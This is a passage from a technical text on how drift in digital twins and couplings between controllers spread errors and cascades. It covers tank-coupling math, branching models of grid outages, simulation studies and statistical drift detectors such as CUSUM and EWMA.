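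A common cause can also make backups fail. In August 2023, the UK's system for processing flight plans received a plan containing a three-letter code that stood for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software chose the wrong place, calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut itself down to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup processed the same plan in the same way, and both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds, according to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). Staff had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period.

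Neither of these systems was a digital twin, but a twin shared by a main controller and its backup would have the same weakness. Drift could make it worse, because an outdated model usually produces a believable number instead of an impossible route, so neither controller would stop.

### Two controllers that are stable only apart

Now suppose two tanks take cooling water from the same main. Let x and y be their temperature errors, in degrees above target. Each controller alone halves its tank's error at every step. But when one tank runs hot, its controller takes more cold water and leaves less for the other, which warms by a fraction c of the first tank's error:

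x(t+1) = 0.5 × x(t) + c × y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5 × y(t) + c × x(t)

If both tanks start with the same error, both errors are multiplied at every step by 0.5 + c, the joint growth factor. (If one tank is too hot and the other too cold by the same amount, the factor is 0.5 − c, so differences between the tanks fade faster than shared errors.) If hot weather also adds a constant d to both errors at every step, they settle at d/(0.5 − c) if c is below 0.5.

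| Fraction c | Joint growth factor | Final error if the weather adds 1 °C a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 °C |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 °C |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 °C |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | none, because the error keeps growing |

At c = 0.4 the tanks are stable, but they amplify a constant disturbance tenfold instead of twofold. A one-off error takes almost seven steps to halve instead of one. At c = 0.6 any shared error grows by 10% a step and doubles in about seven steps, until a valve is fully open or a protective trip stops the process. If an engineer tests each controller while the other tank stays at its target, the error halves at each step and both controllers pass.

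Drift can raise c. A tank with a fouled jacket needs more water to remove the same heat, so each degree of error takes more water away from its neighbour. Adding tanks also raises the joint factor, which is 0.5 + n × c if every tank affects n others equally. A link of c = 0.1 is harmless between two tanks but makes a group of seven unstable.

Loops are more dangerous than one-way links. If the first tank affects the second by a fraction c₁, and the second affects the first by c₂, the growth factor is 0.5 + √(c₁ × c₂). When either fraction is zero, the factor is 0.5, because an error that passes from one tank to the other can't return.

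Automatic schemes can interact badly even when each one works as designed. In July 2024 a component failed on a power line in the eastern United States, and automatic switches repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Some nearby data centres had their own rule, typically to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Testing the switches and the data centres separately would not have revealed the problem.

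### Long lines and networks

An error can grow along a line of controllers even without loops. If each controller in the tank example affects only the next one, with c = 0.6, a steady error becomes 1.2 times as large at each link. After ten links it is about six times its original size, although every controller is stable.

Cars with adaptive cruise control can amplify a disturbance as it passes down a line of them. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, distinguish a "plant stable" system, which settles when nothing disturbs it, from a "string stable" one, in which disturbances shrink from the first car to the last. They recorded seven 2018 car models following a lead car, fitted a mathematical model to each, and found that none was string stable. They then drove seven identical cars in a line behind a lead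 car. A 6 mph change in speed at the front grew by an average of about 23% per car, reaching 25 mph at the back, where the last car's cruise control switched itself off. The cars' controllers had not drifted, so the growth came from how they were designed to follow one another.

Stronger links do not always make errors worse. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained twins to forecast simulated networks of 8 to 64 interacting units. Errors in such networks compound over successive steps, as described earlier, and also pass from unit to unit. In one kind of network, each unit moved towards agreement with its neighbours, and forecast errors stayed low as the researchers strengthened the links. In networks of oscillators, multi-step errors increasingly exceeded one-step errors as the links became stronger. The effect of a stronger link therefore depends on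 whether the link adds to a neighbour's error or pulls the neighbour back towards the others.

### Counting failures with a branching model

Trips and shutdowns are all-or-nothing events, so a model of gradually changing errors does not suit them well. A branching model counts failures instead. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, with an average of λ. One initial failure leads to λ failures on average in the next generation, λ² in the one after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

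1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The total is 2 for λ = 0.5 and 10 for λ = 0.9. These totals match the amplification in the two tanks because both come from the same sum, with λ replacing the joint growth factor.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events. About 41% of cascades then end with the first failure, but the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the mean. Above λ = 1, some cascades die out early and the others spread through much of the system, as *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) explains. At λ = 1.1, about 82% still die out by chance, so the probability that five incidents in a row all stay small is more than a third. A short record of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that a plant's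 λ is below 1.

Power grids have records long enough to estimate λ. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, analysed 8,864 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They treated outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, and outages more than a minute apart as separate stages. This gave 6,254 initial outages and an average λ of 0.29. λ rose from 0.18 at the first stage to 0.38 at the second and 0.52 at the third, then levelled off at about 0.75. A constant λ of 0.29 would predict about 13 outages at the fifth stage, but the utility recorded 95.

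The branching model with these rising values closely matched the distribution of cascade sizes in the same records. Dobson and Carreras also calculated that reducing λ at the early stages does the most to prevent large cascades. Twins that update every few minutes may be too slow to help, since the first stages can pass between updates.

### What the models leave out

The rise in λ could mean that each outage weakens the grid and makes the next more likely, or that long cascades happen mostly on bad days, such as during storms, when λ is high from the start. Outage times alone cannot show which is right. They cannot even show whether a cascade occurred, because a storm that knocks out five lines within an hour looks like a cascade even if no outage caused another. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) studied 19 years of records from the Bonneville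 Power Administration, a US utility. It still grouped outages by the minute in which they began, but also used the lines' positions in the network. It notes that the lines' physical locations would let researchers relate outages to the weather more reliably.

The basic branching model also treats all failures as alike. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, allow for several types, such as line outages and lost customer demand. They replace λ with a table of numbers, one for each way a failure of one type can cause failures of another. For a plant with digital twins, such a table could separate wrong forecasts, wrong commands and equipment trips. Filling it in requires records that link each failure to its cause.

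Both models treat the strength of the links as fixed, whereas protective devices act at thresholds. In the Virginia event, the second wave was 37% as large as the first. At a constant ratio, a third wave of about 400 MW would have followed, but none did. On 28 April 2025, by contrast, rising voltage and generator disconnections continued until mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes that blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, generator disconnections and other factors. An estimate of λ from ordinary days may therefore be far too low for a grid already under strain.

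The two-tank model also assumes that the controllers act at the same moment and that their effects are proportional to their errors. Delays can destabilise a loop that is stable according to the formula. A physical limit, such as a valve that cannot open any further, can stop an error from growing, though the tank may by then be too hot to use.

### Features that weaken the links

Small improvements matter most near the limit. Reducing c from 0.4 to 0.3, or λ from 0.9 to 0.8, cuts the amplification from ten to five.

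A buffer between two units lowers c for a while. A stock of 400 parts covers a shortfall of 50 an hour for eight hours, so a brief mistake doesn't affect the next machine. But drift persists, and the stock runs out unless someone finds the error in that time. Slow physical processes have a similar effect. A large tank of water hardly warms during a two-minute mistake, which gives neighbouring units time to respond. Where the process is fast, engineers can add a delay. After the California fire, inverter manufacturers recommended that inverters wait briefly before disconnecting, long enough for the distorted signal to pass.

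Independent sensors and trips that don't use the twin protect against failures with a common cause, but a second copy of the same software does not, as the failure of the UK flight system shows.

Limits on authority stop a wrong decision from taking effect in full. Addington proposes scoring each action by its cost and its effect on safety. The twin could carry out low-scoring actions by itself, staff would have 30 seconds to veto mid-scoring ones, and the highest-scoring actions would need two people's signatures. In a simulation of a small supply chain, the scheme blocked 1.8% of valid actions, rising to 9.7% with tighter thresholds. The scheme scores actions one at a time, so it could miss a drifted twin that places thousands of small, slightly wrong orders.

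### Do linked twins cause cascades or prevent them?

Linked twins might prevent more cascades than they cause. Grieves and Vickers (2017), in *Digital Twin*, start from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that we should expect serious accidents in tightly coupled systems whose interactions people cannot easily follow. They propose twins as a remedy because engineers can use simulations to find dangerous interactions before a system enters service, and to predict events once it is operating. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, makes a similar proposal for data centres, where twins would check the actions of AI agents before those actions affect computers, networks and power supplies. Addington worries that a twin with the power to act creates a new source of error that ordinary security tools do not detect. All three rely mainly on argument.

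Simulations of power grids provide some evidence. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) linked a model of the Polish grid to a communication network and made 5% of the grid's nodes fail at random. A control centre used the network to find overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines tripped. More links between the two networks made the grid more robust, even when local power cuts could also disable parts of the communication network. The result reversed when a communication failure immediately disconnected the generators and customers at that location. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, likewise concludes that links help if the power station keeps running when its control unit fails, but do harm otherwise. Korkali and colleagues consider the harmful version unrealistic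 for a well-designed grid, and recommend backup batteries to stop failures from spreading between the two networks.

These results support linking controllers, but not to outdated twins. In the simulated grid, a communication node either worked or stopped, and the control centre chose the best action from correct measurements. A drifted twin keeps sending wrong commands, so its failure acts directly on the plant, as in the harmful version.

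Nguyen and Nguyen come closer to testing a wrong model. They used twins of the oscillator networks to choose which links to change so that the oscillators would synchronise. A planner that used several learned twins together achieved about 99% of the possible improvement over a random choice, despite imperfect forecasts. A planner with a single, deliberately simplified twin achieved about 72%, so an inaccurate twin was still much better than none. However, the planner only had to rank a short list of changes, and its choices did not affect the twin's data, whereas in a running plant they would.

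## Simulation experiments that put drift into a running loop

In a simulation, researchers can run the same plant twice, once with drift and once without, and compare the results. They also know the true state of the simulated plant, so they can follow an error from a sensor reading to a decision and then to a physical result. In some of these experiments, drift changes many decisions but does almost no harm, while in others it causes safety violations. Much of the difference depends on whether the errors cancel out and how much time there is to correct them.

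### Drifting sensors in a simulated building

*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 building zones over 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller checked each zone's carbon dioxide (CO₂) reading. If the reading was 1,000 parts per million (ppm) or more, the controller raised the ventilation to 1.8 times its normal rate.

The study separates three kinds of error. Sensor error is the difference between the reading and the true CO₂ level. Decision error occurs when the controller chooses a different action from the one it would choose given the true level. Outcome error is the resulting difference in air quality, energy use or comfort. To measure decision and outcome error, Saad Saoud ran a second controller that followed the same rule but received the true level. Both controllers faced the same occupancy, weather and random disturbances.

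The sensor errors followed a random walk, in which small random changes, equally likely to be up or down, add up over time. At the nominal rate, the daily changes had a standard deviation of 6 ppm. If each day's change is independent, a typical sensor is off by about 33 ppm after 30 days, or about 260 ppm at eight times the nominal rate.

At nominal drift, the controller chose a different action from the perfectly informed controller on 2.59% of decisions. At eight times nominal drift, it did so on 7.00%, with somewhat more unnecessary boosts than missed ones. Even then, the physical results barely changed. The share of time above 1,000 ppm fell by 0.2 percentage points, energy use rose by about 0.3%, and comfort fell by less than 0.1 on a 100-point scale.

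Saad Saoud also tested two controllers that processed the readings first. One used the median of the last three valid readings, to smooth out noise. The other added checks for impossible values and sudden jumps, and used occupancy as a guide when it had no CO₂ estimate. At nominal drift, the results were as follows:

| Controller | Decisions that differ from the informed controller | Time above 1,000 ppm | Energy per 15 minutes | Comfort score |
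|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boost at all | 41.3% | 48.2% | 3.19 kWh | 73.3 |
| Perfectly informed | 0% | 41.3% | 3.59 kWh | 84.3 |
| Raw readings | 2.59% | 41.3% | 3.59 kWh | 84.3 |
| Smoothed readings | 6.31% | 41.2% | 3.59 kWh | 84.2 |
| Smoothed readings with checks | 6.31% | 41.2% | 3.59 kWh | 84.2 |

Smoothing more than doubled the decision error because it made the controller rely on about half an hour of past readings, so the median crossed 1,000 ppm later than the CO₂ level did. The extra checks made no difference because they rejected only jumps of more than 800 ppm or readings outside 380 to 5,000 ppm, and slow drift rarely produces either.

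A further set of tests combined drift of up to four times nominal with the loss of up to 20% of readings. Three controllers and 16 levels of stress gave 48 combinations. Saad Saoud had defined a material difference in advance as 10% of decisions, two percentage points of time above 1,000 ppm, or one comfort point. No combination reached any of these thresholds.

### Why the wrong decisions did little harm

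CO₂ levels in the simulation respond slowly, with a time constant of 45 minutes. Suppose a room would settle at 1,320 ppm with normal ventilation and at 920 ppm with the boost. The level moves only 28% of the way to its new steady level in one 15-minute step, so one missed boost leaves the room about 113 ppm higher than it should be. If the controller then acts correctly, the excess falls to about 30 ppm within an hour.

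Many of the errors also cancelled out. Unnecessary boosts and missed boosts were almost equally common at nominal drift, so total ventilation hardly changed. Most readings were also probably too far from 1,000 ppm for drift to change whether the boost came on. For example, a room at 2,000 ppm gets the boost even if its sensor reads 260 ppm too low.

The thresholds for a material difference were fairly generous. Even the perfectly informed controller reduced the time above 1,000 ppm by only seven percentage points, so a controller could lose more than a quarter of that benefit without crossing the two-point threshold. But the measured losses were far smaller. At eight times nominal drift, the controller with raw readings lost less than 1% of the comfort gained from ventilation control.

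Saad Saoud warns that a persistent bias may do more damage than this random drift, and recommends testing it next. If the sensor in the example room always reads 100 ppm too low, the boost starts at a true level of 1,100 ppm every time. Every error is then a missed boost, so the errors don't cancel out. As in the earlier example of the tank with a biased sensor, feedback can hold a reading on target while the true value stays wrong. Even in the random drift experiment, averaging the results over all the zones could hide one zone that was stuffy for days and another that wasted energy.

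The building's controller also had no forecasting model that could go out of date; it compared each reading with a fixed number. Saad Saoud notes that decision errors could affect physical results more under model predictive control or where zones influence one another.

### Errors that pass from module to module

A sensor error can spread to more parts of a twin when the twin is built as a chain of models. In *Hidden Markov Inference Framework for Error Propagation Mitigation in Modular Digital Twins*, Najafi and Mirzaei simulated a chain of six modules: an actuator, a mass on a spring, two position sensors, a step that combines their readings, and a performance score. A detailed physical simulation served as the plant, and the twin approximated it with simple linear models that predict each module's output from past inputs and outputs.

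The researchers then injected faults on a schedule. After five seconds of normal operation, they added noise to the sensors, then weakened the position response, and finally gave one sensor a steadily growing offset. The weakened response changed the position residual and then the residual of the performance score. The drifting sensor affected the combined reading, which is a weighted average of the two sensors' readings. If the drifting sensor has a weight of 60%, a 10 mm offset shifts the combined reading by 6 mm.

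To work out which fault was present, Najafi and Mirzaei used a hidden Markov model. It assumes that the system switches between a few conditions that nobody observes directly, and that each condition produces residuals with its own average and spread. An algorithm learns these patterns and calculates the probability of each condition at each moment. The twin can then subtract the error it expects:

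correction = sum over conditions of (probability of the condition × average residual in that condition)

For example, if the probability of drift is 70%, the average residual under drift is 5 mm, and the average in normal operation is zero, the correction is 3.5 mm. (Najafi and Mirzaei applied only 80% of the correction and limited how fast it could change.)

The method identified most of the injected faults but had difficulty distinguishing noisy sensors from normal operation, because noise widens the spread of the residuals without moving their average much. In a separate test of the twin's ordinary modelling errors, the correction reduced the error in predicted position by 23% to 40% across 36 combinations of sensor noise and weighting.

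A live twin would probably gain less, because the calculation used the whole recording, including data from after each moment it corrected, and measured residuals against the true state of the simulated plant. The actuator commands followed a fixed pattern, so the twin's errors could not lead to wrong actions. The experiment shows how errors spread through a model, but it contains no decision error or outcome error.

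Their follow-up, *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins*, adds decisions about repairs. At each step, software chooses to do nothing or to intervene, for instance by filtering the readings more heavily or refitting the model of the plant. A planner that knew the true condition performed best. Another, which used uncertain fault labels to track the probability of each condition, performed about 95% as well. The researchers assumed how likely each repair was to work, so the 95% measures how good the planning was, not how well the repairs work.

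Najafi and Mirzaei also cite *Uncertainty analysis of digital twin model of mine ventilation system*, which Peng Cao and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. According to Najafi and Mirzaei, a 5% change in a core parameter made the twin lose about 34% of its correct airflow data points. This figure measures how many predictions stopped being correct, not how wrong they became. In the standard formula for mine ventilation, pressure equals resistance times the square of the airflow, so at a fixed pressure, a 5% error in one tunnel's resistance changes the calculated airflow by only about 2.4%. If the tolerance for a correct point is narrow, many such small errors could move a third of the points outside it. As cited, the result concerns the model's accuracy and doesn't show that a controller would make worse decisions or that miners would get less air.

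### A reactor controller that checks its own forecasts

Researchers in the United States built a more complete chain from sensor to decision, the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), which recommends actions to a nuclear reactor's operators. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, tested it on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, in which two pumps circulate liquid sodium to cool the core. When one pump weakens, NAMAC recommends how hard to run the other and when to start.

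The recommendation depends on two twins, both neural networks. Peak fuel temperature is hard to measure directly, so a diagnosis twin estimates it from the sodium temperature at three points. A prognosis twin uses that estimate and other data to forecast the outcome of each available option. In one demonstration, NAMAC compared 245 options and recommended increasing the healthy pump's torque by about 12%. It forecast a peak fuel temperature of 608.7 °C, about 3 °C above normal.

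The diagnosis twin can amplify small sensor errors. Lin and colleagues added random noise to the sodium temperature at the core outlet, with a standard deviation of 0.1% of the reading, or about 0.4 °C. This made the typical error in the estimated fuel temperature about ten times as large. The noise barely affected an older type of network, but that network was much less accurate for pump faults outside its training data. The researchers chose the newer network because it handled unfamiliar faults and noise in the other two temperatures better.

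Small forecast errors can also change how options are ranked. NAMAC gives an option 5 points for every second that reactor power stays within 10% of normal, 1 point for every second it is 10% to 20% away, and −10 points for every second it is further away. A small error near a boundary can change the score a lot, just as a small sensor error near 1,000 ppm could change the building's ventilation. When Lin and colleagues moved the boundaries to 15% and 30%, the average error in the power score fell from 107% to 0.4%.

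After a recommendation takes effect, a discrepancy checker compares the forecast with what happens. If the gap in fuel temperature or reactor power exceeds 10% of its normal value, the checker triggers a shutdown. In the demonstration, all the gaps were below 1%. Lin and colleagues then simulated 46 pump faults of varying speed and severity. Three exceeded the limit, and in all three the pump lost all its torque within 10 seconds.

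The 10% limit, which the researchers chose for demonstration, is too loose for fuel temperature. It allows an error of about 61 °C, which is most of the 79 °C between the normal temperature and the operating limit of 685 °C. The original checker also averaged the error over time, so a sudden error after a long period of good forecasts could have little effect on the average.

Wang, Dinh and Lin (2024), in *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*, revised the checker to use the gap at the moment of the check. They also added a test of whether the diagnosis twin's training data cover the current conditions, and the checker orders a shutdown if they do not.

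The checker can still miss errors in fuel temperature. No sensor measures this temperature, so the checker compares the prognosis twin's forecast with the diagnosis twin's estimate. If a sodium sensor reads too low throughout, both figures can be too low by a similar amount and the gap between them can stay small. The comparison for reactor power is more independent because it uses a direct measurement. Wang and colleagues included sensor failure detection in their plan for NAMAC but had not yet built it.

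They also calculated 79% confidence that NAMAC gives correct recommendations during operation. This is a combination of separate judgments:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79

Each 0.9 is the researchers' own confidence in one of the two discrepancy limits. The 0.99s come from tests of the data coverage check. The researchers set confidence in normally working sensors to 1 and assume that NAMAC would detect any that fail. If they used 0.9 instead, the total would drop to 71%. The result is not a measured success rate, and Wang and colleagues note that their method may give only a lower limit on confidence.

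NAMAC's tests also provide little evidence about how it would perform in an ageing reactor. Lin and colleagues used the same simulator to generate the training data and to represent the reactor in the tests. Although the tests included unfamiliar pump faults, the reactor's physics never differed from the physics behind the twins' training data.

### Experiments in which drift caused failures

Drift did more damage when the controller had little time to make corrections. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a planner that steered around obstacles at 4 metres a second. The planner's models had learned from data with a friction coefficient of 1.0, and the researchers lowered the friction without updating the models. The tests used 16 obstacle layouts that were not in the training data. At a friction of 0.85, the planner was unsafe in three layouts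 and reached its goal in ten. At 0.70, it was unsafe in seven and reached its goal in six.

Friction mattered so much because it changes the stopping distance. If braking depends only on grip, a basic calculation gives a shortest stopping distance from 4 metres a second of 0.82 m at a friction coefficient of 1.0 and 1.16 m at 0.70. A planner that leaves one metre therefore stops in time at 1.0 but hits the obstacle at 0.70. In the simulated building, the effects of a wrong decision could fade over the following hour, but a better decision later cannot undo a collision.

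The researchers also tested the planner with a safety filter, which changes commands that it predicts will be unsafe. The filter reduced the number of unsafe layouts to zero at a friction of 0.85 and to one at 0.70, even though its own models were also out of date. With only 16 layouts, the difference at 0.70 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Violations can also occur in slower plants. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a security system that keeps changing an industrial control system to confuse attackers, and uses a digital twin to check that the changes are safe. The researchers made the twin outdated by altering its actuator parameters. A 10% loss of efficiency increased the squared tracking error by 85% (a 36% increase in typical error) and caused one violation in 50 runs. Performance declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that the twin would need retraining once drift passed about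 15%.

The harm from an outdated twin also depends on whether the best setting is in the middle of its range or at one end. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) simulated programs that compete to control a mobile phone network, using a twin to resolve conflicts between their commands. The best setting was a blend of about 53% of one command and 47% of the other. As the twin drifted, the loss from following it without checking its accuracy rose sharply. An accuracy check limited the loss by returning to the last setting that had worked in the live network. This check helped most when the best setting was in the middle of the range. When the best setting is at one end, a drifted twin may still lead to it, because the setting cannot go any further in that direction.

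A controller can also cause drift through its own actions. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, trained neural networks on recorded data and then used them to control a simulated oscillator. The networks' actions moved the oscillator into states that differed from those in the training data, even though nothing in the oscillator had worn out or broken. Networks that stayed fixed failed as the motion diverged from its intended path, while limited continuous learning reduced the divergence.

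*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) tested controllers whose models stayed fixed while the plant's behaviour gradually changed. This drift reduced the performance of both ordinary and robust model predictive control. The ordinary version had persistently poor tracking, while the robust version stayed within its limits but was overcautious.

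Adapting to drift may not prevent violations if the model cannot represent the change. *Neural Barriers* (2026) provides useful evidence from physical experiments in turbulent wind. One controller adapted to uncertainty in its model but still broke its safety limits when conditions changed drastically, because its correction was too simple to match the wind's effect. Controllers that learned a more detailed correction did much better. However, a sudden gust is a different problem from months of wear.

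### What simulated drift can establish

These experiments can show cause and effect unusually clearly. If two simulated buildings have the same occupants, weather and random disturbances, and only one has a drifting sensor, the drift must cause any difference between them. Operators of a real building cannot make this comparison directly because the same month never repeats. One clear result is also enough to disprove a general claim. The building simulation shows that drift can change decisions without noticeable harm, but the obstacle tests show that such changes are not always harmless.

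The experiments cannot show how often drift causes harm in practice, because the researchers chose the size and form of the drift. Saad Saoud states that the simulated building's parameters are not estimated from any real building, and some of its CO₂ levels exceeded 8,000 ppm. The program passed 11 automated tests, but these check that it follows its design, not that the design matches a real building.

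Small samples make the rates more uncertain. One violation in 50 runs, as in *BALLAST*, is consistent with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 11%. More runs would narrow that range for the simulated plant but would not make the simulation more realistic.

An experiment's results also depend on whether it changes the twin or the plant. *BALLAST* altered the twin and left the simulated plant in perfect condition. This isolates the effect of bad forecasts, but real wear would also weaken the actuators that have to correct the mistakes. The paper notes that its residual monitor compares sensor readings with the actuators' normal behaviour and does not use the twin, so this experiment did not test whether the monitor works on worn equipment.

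Better experiments would train the twin on one simulator and use a different one, or recorded data, to represent the plant. They would also include steady bias and take drift rates from maintenance records. Most would still leave out the operator. NAMAC's recommendations take effect only if a person accepts them, but the simulation applied them directly to the pump.

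## Detecting drift: the methods and their measured delays

A drift detector compares recent data with a record of normal operation and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold shortens the detection delay, the time from the start of the drift to the alarm, but causes more false alarms. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) defines a perfect detector as one with no false alarms and no delay. Real data are noisy, so engineers have to accept some of both, and how much depends on the size and speed of the drift. Some kinds of drift barely change the residuals, which makes them hard to detect at any threshold.

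### Adding up the residuals

A single residual can be large by chance, but chance rarely produces a long run of residuals on the same side of zero. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart makes use of this. The software divides each residual by its normal standard deviation and then updates two running sums:

upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + residual − k)

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − residual − k)

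A two-sided CUSUM test raises an alarm when either of its cumulative sums exceeds a threshold h. At every step, the test subtracts a reference value k from both sums to allow for noise, which pulls them back towards zero while the model is right. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

In the earlier example, the tank with the fouled cooling jacket settled at 80.5 °C while its twin kept predicting 80 °C, so the residual averaged +0.5 °C. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, this is a shift of one standard deviation. The upper sum then gains 0.5 a minute on average and passes 5 after about ten minutes.

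JMP, a statistics software company, publishes the average number of samples before an alarm at these settings. The table below compares these averages with those for a Shewhart chart, an older method that raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from normal. The last column applies the CUSUM figures to a sensor whose bias grows by a fixed amount with each sample.

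| Steady shift in the residual (standard deviations) | Samples to alarm, Shewhart | Samples to alarm, CUSUM | Bias at the CUSUM alarm, if it grows by this much per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | – |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 | 13 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10 |

With no drift, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm every 465 samples on average, a figure that the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* confirms. At one sample a minute, that is just under eight hours. The chart detects a one-deviation shift in about 10 samples but takes 139 to detect a quarter-deviation shift. The smaller shift is less than k, so the upper sum still tends to fall, and the chart gives an alarm only when a chance run of high readings pushes the sum past its limit.

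The one-step residual shows only the latest growth in the bias, as with the slipping thermometer described earlier, so a steadily growing bias looks like a constant shift. A bias that grows by a quarter of a deviation per sample has therefore reached about 35 deviations by the time of the average alarm, while one that grows four times as fast has reached only about 10.

The chart cannot detect very slow drift. The thermometer that drifts by 0.01 °C a minute shifts the residual by 0.02 standard deviations. By a standard approximation, the chart would raise an alarm only about 1% sooner than with a healthy thermometer. By that time the reading would be more than 4 °C wrong, and the alarm would look like a false alarm.

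These figures assume independent residuals. If a slow disturbance that the model leaves out keeps the residuals high or low for several samples in a row, the sums build up more often and cause more false alarms.

### The price of fewer false alarms

Run lengths vary widely around their average. In a simulation by another software company, SigmaXL, a CUSUM chart that averaged about 370 samples between false alarms had a median of 255. A plant also has more than one residual to watch. If 100 independent charts each take a sample every minute and give a false alarm every 465 samples on average, the plant gets one about every five minutes, and operators may learn to ignore the alarms.

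Changing the settings helps with some shifts and hurts with others. The last two rows here come from the same standard approximation:

| Settings | Samples between false alarms | Delay for a one-deviation shift | Delay for a quarter-deviation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 10 | 139 |
| k = 0.5, h = 10 | about 71,000 | about 20 | about 2,100 |
| k = 0.125, h = 13 | about 480 | about 16 | about 82 |

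Doubling the threshold is a good trade-off for large shifts. At one sample a minute, it spaces false alarms seven weeks apart and only doubles the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, however, the delay grows from just over two hours to about a day and a half.

A smaller k makes the chart more sensitive to small shifts but slower to catch large ones. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, setting k to half the shift that the engineer wants to catch gives the shortest average delay for that shift among charts with the same false alarm rate. With k = 0.125, the delay for the quarter-deviation shift falls to about 82 samples, and the growing bias reaches about 21 deviations instead of 35.

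All these delays are in samples, so a delay of ten samples means ten minutes for a thermometer that reports every minute but ten days for a daily laboratory test.

The EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart uses a running average in place of sums:

new average = λ × latest residual + (1 − λ) × previous average

The weight λ gives the chart a memory of roughly 1/λ samples. Suppose the alarm limit is three times the normal standard deviation of this average. With λ = 0.1, a one-deviation shift pushes the average past the limit after about 11 samples, but a quarter-deviation shift never does so unless noise adds to it. With λ = 0.01, the two shifts take about 24 and 190 samples to detect. Choosing λ therefore involves much the same trade-off as choosing k in CUSUM.

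### Comparing old data with new

Other detectors compare a window of recent data with an older one. They can work on residuals or directly on measurements such as temperatures and valve openings. If they use only the model's inputs, they don't have to wait for the outcome.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) tries many ways of splitting its window of stored data into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a calculated limit, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the plant is steady and shrinks after a change. In the basic version, which handles values between 0 and 1, the averages have to differ by about 0.17 at a common setting when each part has 500 samples, and by about 0.06 when each has 5,000. Practical versions use a tighter limit that takes the spread of the data into account. ADWIN compares only averages,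 so it can miss a sensor becoming noisier if its average stays the same.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions of two windows of data. It calculates the fraction of each window that lies below every value, then takes the largest gap between the two fractions. With 100 samples in each window, a gap above about 0.19 counts as a change at the usual 5% level. A shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed data creates a gap of 0.38, which is easy to detect. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation creates a gap of only 0.10, so each window would need almost 400 samples. The test can also detect a change in spread, but it examines one variable at a time, so it misses a change in how two variables move together.

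Maximum mean discrepancy can compare many variables at once. It scores the similarity of every pair of samples, close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones, and then calculates

average similarity within the old window + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

The result is near zero if both windows come from the same distribution. The method depends heavily on the distance at which two samples stop counting as similar. Every pair scores about 1 if that distance is far too large and about 0 if it is far too small, so in both cases the result is near zero even when the distributions differ.

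All these methods can miss gradual drift if the older window moves along with the newer one. Suppose a temperature rises by 0.001 standard deviations per sample. Two adjacent windows of 100 samples then differ by only 0.1 standard deviations on average, however long the drift lasts. The difference from a fixed window at the start reaches a full standard deviation after 1,000 samples. However, a fixed window also makes the methods react to harmless changes, such as warmer weather, and it eventually goes out of date.

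### Watching the gradient of the model's loss

Some model errors produce residuals that cancel out. In the tank whose valve had 1.5 times its expected effect, a disturbance of 10 cm produced residuals of −5, 2.5 and −1.25 cm. If normal noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the lower CUSUM sum rises to 4.5 and then falls back to 1.5. It never reaches 5, although the twin is badly wrong about the valve.

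Multiplying each residual by the controller's adjustment fixes this. The adjustments were −10, 5 and −2.5 units, so the products are 50, 12.5 and about 3.1. All are positive because the valve had more effect than the twin predicted in both directions. Up to a constant factor, this product is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which statisticians call the score. It shows how each parameter would have to change to make the observed result more probable.

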